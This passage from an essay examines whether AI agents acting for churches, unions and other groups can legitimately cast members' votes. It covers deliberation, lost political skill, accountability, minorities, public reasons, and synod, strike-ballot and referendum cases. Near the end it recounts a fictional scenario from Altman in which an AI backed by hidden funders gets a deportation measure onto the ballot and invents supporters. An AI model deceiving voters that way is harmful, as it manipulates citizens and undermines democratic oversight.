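The premise that people already follow their group also leaves out that they can decide whether to follow it on each ballot. A Catholic who takes a bishop's advice on Sunday can still change their mind before voting on Thursday. If voting is an exercise of judgment, a Catholic who votes as the bishop advised has judged that the bishop is right about this ballot, but an agent's default vote doesn't record any such judgment by the member.

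In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) test AI tools against six democratic values: equal standing, authorisation of those in power, participation, peaceful acceptance of results, the chance to change one's mind and good collective decisions. They accept that a capable proxy could represent some people's preferences more faithfully than a politician does, and they think the idea is worth testing. But they object that existing designs treat preferences as fixed and give people no chance to change them by meeting those they disagree with.

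Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that a personal proxy could partly avoid this by asking its user again before each vote. But it still couldn't give the user the experience of seeing an issue from an opponent's point of view. This is a bigger problem for a group agent, because its charter may stay the same for years and was written by people who already had a lot in common.

A defender could reply that members exercise their judgment earlier, when they argue about the charter at a congress. The agent then applies the result, much as a judge applies a law that others debated. This argument works best when the charter clearly determines how to vote. It fails when a measure raises an issue nobody discussed, such as the vegetarian society's vote on cell-grown meat. It also does little to justify voting on behalf of members who joined after the debate.

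Lazar and Manuali also argue that losers need a procedure they can understand and check. A majority vote qualifies, but a language model that turns everyone's opinions into a decision doesn't, because nobody can inspect or reproduce how it reached that decision. This objection only partly applies to group agents. If agents cast ordinary votes, anyone can still count them, and the losers can see that they lost, but they can't check why the model read the charter as it did.

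Nobody can check why a human voter chose one side either, as the defender could add. But a human voter's odd reasons affect only one vote, while an agent that misreads the charter can affect thousands of votes.

### Loss of political skill

The best reason to use an agent is that people have little time for politics, but they learn politics by spending time on it and could lose that ability if an agent does it for them. Sanders and Schneier call this loss the most foundational concern about AI proxies. Following Aristotle, they argue that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having them for an AI to discover. They also worry that people could start to believe the AI's account of their views and lose any conviction of their own.

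There is no direct evidence yet on whether people who let agents vote for them become worse at judging policies, since almost nobody has used an agent for long enough. A rough comparison comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI then fell from about 28% to 22%. Other things may have changed at the clinics, and spotting a growth is a narrower skill than judging a policy. But the doctors were trained professionals who used their skill every week, so voters, who get much less practice, may be at least as likely to lose theirs.

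How much practice members lose by letting an agent vote depends on what they would do otherwise. Few members of a large association read the proposed changes to its bylaws now, so an agent takes away little practice. A member who reads two paragraphs from the agent on each of twenty ballots may even learn more than before. Sanders and Schneier suggest that people might accept forgetting how to drive, but probably not how to run a democracy.

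The objection is therefore strongest against default and binding votes, which require no effort from the member. A group could reduce the loss by having its agent explain the best case on each side before it shows its recommendation. It could also choose some ballots each year, including the most important ones, on which the agent only gives information. Members would then get some practice, though only if they took part.

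### Who answers for the vote

Members may be able to inspect the text an agent applies and still have no one to answer for how it was applied. If a union's agent votes for a merger that eliminates 300 jobs, members can read the clause it relied on, but they can't make anyone explain the vote or resign over it. Lazar and Manuali raise this point about AI summaries of public consultations. People who write bad summaries can be held to account, whereas a model can't, and its mistakes can spread across far more cases.

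But elections are legitimate even though ordinary voters don't have to answer to anyone, which the secret ballot is designed to ensure. Those voters act for themselves, and if they vote badly they have mainly their own conscience to face. An agent's builder who controls 9,000 other people's votes is acting for others. That makes the builder closer to a politician, and people expect politicians to explain themselves.

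Election law has a useful model for this. Under the rules that the Election Court applied to Rahman, a candidate can lose an election because campaigners used undue influence, even if the candidate did not order it. To avoid this, the candidate has to prove that the campaigners acted against orders, that the campaign took all reasonable steps to prevent such offences, that the offences were trivial and that the election was otherwise clean.

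A group could adopt a similar rule, making a named officer responsible for every vote its agent casts. The officer would lose the post over a serious error unless they could show that they had tested the agent properly. This would give the officer a strong reason to check the agent and would discourage them from blaming the model.

### Minorities inside the group

Sanders and Schneier hope that AI proxies will make minority votes matter more, because each person would have their own representative instead of sharing one with a district. A group agent's bloc vote can have the opposite effect, because it hides any minority inside the group.

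A bloc vote can harm a dissenting minority even when it doesn't change the result. Suppose 45% of a church's members oppose its position on divorce. In an ordinary ballot they lose 55 to 45, and everyone learns that the position has only narrow support. Other members may then be more willing to speak up, and leaders may look for a compromise. If an agent casts every vote for the church's position, the church appears unanimous, and members who disagree may think they are alone.

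Defenders can fairly reply that majorities overrule minorities in every democracy. People who lose one vote can accept the result because they might win the next. Lazar and Manuali concede that this reason is weaker for people who always lose. Minorities in a group with a fixed charter are often in that position, since the agent would vote the same way next year even if they persuaded half the members.

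Letting members override the agent's vote easily and in private would answer much of this objection, especially if the group published how many did so. That number would understate the disagreement, but it would give dissenters some evidence that others agree with them.

### Doctrine and public reasons

Outsiders can read a written value set to learn what an agent follows, but this may not give them any reason to accept the result of a vote. For example, a terminally ill atheist might lose a vote on assisted dying because a church's agent cited the Catechism on behalf of two million members. The atheist could read the cited passage in full and still have no more reason to obey it than before.

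The philosopher John Rawls argued that on the most basic political questions, citizens should be able to justify their votes with *public reasons*, which others can accept whatever their religion. Concern about pressure on disabled patients would count, but the authority of the Church wouldn't. Rawls later accepted that people may argue from religious doctrine, as long as they also give public reasons in due course. Critics object that this asks more of believers than of others, and point out that campaigners against slavery and segregation drew on the Bible.

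Many people vote on religious grounds without telling anyone, and their votes still count. An agent that publishes its reasons would be more open than they are. It could also publish a second explanation that doesn't appeal to scripture, which would at least formally meet Rawls' later condition.

A language model can write a decent secular argument for almost any vote. If doctrine has already settled the agent's choice, the public reasons it gives don't affect its vote. A group could make those reasons count by having the agent abstain whenever it finds only doctrinal grounds, but many churches would refuse because upholding doctrine is why they want an agent. This objection applies mainly to decisions that bind outsiders, since doctrine is a reason that members of a church share, at least in principle.

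### A synod vote

A synod is an assembly that governs or advises a church. Its members are supposed to share a faith, so the objection about public reasons is weak here. Two other problems are more serious.

A synod often has to decide what the church's doctrine should be. In November 2012 a majority in all three houses of the Church of England's General Synod voted to allow women to become bishops. The measure failed because the House of Laity voted 132 to 74 in favour, six votes short of the two-thirds it needed. After further talks, some led by mediators, a synod with largely the same members approved a revised plan in July 2014, with the laity voting 152 to 45 in favour.

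An agent bound to the existing rules would have had a reason both times to vote against changing them, while one bound to a broader principle, such as the equality of believers, might have voted for the change both times. The delay was meant to allow for talks, which would have persuaded neither agent. A group agent shouldn't vote on amendments to its own source text, because the text can't settle whether the group should change it.

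Synod members are also meant to listen to each other. Catholic canon law doesn't let an absent member of a diocesan synod send even a human proxy. The members only advise the bishop, who makes the final decision, so a vote that nobody thought about would defeat the purpose of asking them. A synod member could reasonably use an agent to check how a motion fits with earlier decisions, but letting it vote would be hard to justify, even if the church's rules allowed it.

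### A union ballot

Unions have a better case for agents because members join partly to act together, and many union votes concern routine matters. If a member has knowingly switched on the agent and can easily override it, the agent's vote on a matter such as the date of the annual conference could be legitimate.

In a strike ballot, by contrast, British law has long required voters to mark the voting paper themselves, without interference from the union. From 2017 it also required at least half of those entitled to vote to take part, although legislation passed in 2025 provides for removing this threshold. Suppose 4,000 of a union's 10,000 members vote and 3,600 of them support a strike. Under the threshold, the ballot fails. If an agent votes on behalf of the other 6,000, turnout reaches 100% and the threshold no longer measures how many members took part themselves.

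The result also has to be a realistic guide to what members will do. Members who vote for a strike signal that they are prepared to lose pay, and how hard the employer bargains depends on how many of them there are. An agent that casts 6,000 votes for a strike can't make 6,000 people join the picket line. If the employer knows this, the extra votes give the union little leverage in negotiations. If the union's leaders forget it, they could call a strike that collapses.

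A union's agent should probably explain a strike ballot and recommend a vote, but leave the voting to members. The same applies to a pay deal like the teachers' two-tier offer, because if the agent voted, it would be deciding which members bear the cost.

### A national referendum

A referendum is the hardest case to defend, because every objection applies and the result binds millions of people who never joined the group. A single large group could also decide the outcome.

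Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion shows how. About 64% of registered voters took part, and 66.4% of them voted to remove the constitution's ban. In the 2016 census, about 78% of the population had described themselves as Catholic. Suppose a Catholic agent had left everyone who voted alone and only cast votes for the Catholics who stayed at home, following the Church's teaching each time. If those who stayed at home were as likely to be Catholic as everyone else, the result would have been:

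| Share of registered voters | Actual vote | With the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the ban | 43% | 43% |
| Keep the ban | 22% | 50% |
| No vote | 36% | 8% |

The ban would have survived by about 54% to 46% of the votes cast, even though those who went to the polls had rejected it by almost two to one. In practice, some people would have overridden the agent or never signed up. But in this calculation the result changes without anyone changing their mind, and many Irish people who call themselves Catholic on the census don't follow the Church on abortion.

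Those who wanted to remove the ban would have had good reason to reject this result, because it would be much harder to accept losing to votes that agents had derived from a census category and a catechism than to neighbours who had thought about the question and disagreed.

A church or party can still publish its views and let its agent explain them, within the limits on spiritual pressure. Lazar and Manuali similarly want to keep language models out of formal decisions but think the models could improve public debate, for example by helping people find information or understand official language.

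AI may also increase the demand for voting agents by making referendums more common. Altman (2026) argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI makes it cheaper to draft proposals, gather signatures and persuade voters. In his fictional example, set in 2029, an AI system backed by hidden funders drafts a proposal for mass deportations, gets it onto the ballot and invents large numbers of supporters to argue for it. The proposal passes with 58% of the vote. If AI puts more proposals on the ballot than people have time to read, voters will have more reason to let another AI vote for them, and a proposal could become law with very little human thought in either the drafting or the voting.

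Altman prefers "augmented deliberation", in which AI supports public debate, and proposes watermarks on AI content, public-interest AI platforms and independent audits. Limiting the number of proposals on each ballot would also help, because people with fewer questions to decide have less need of an agent.
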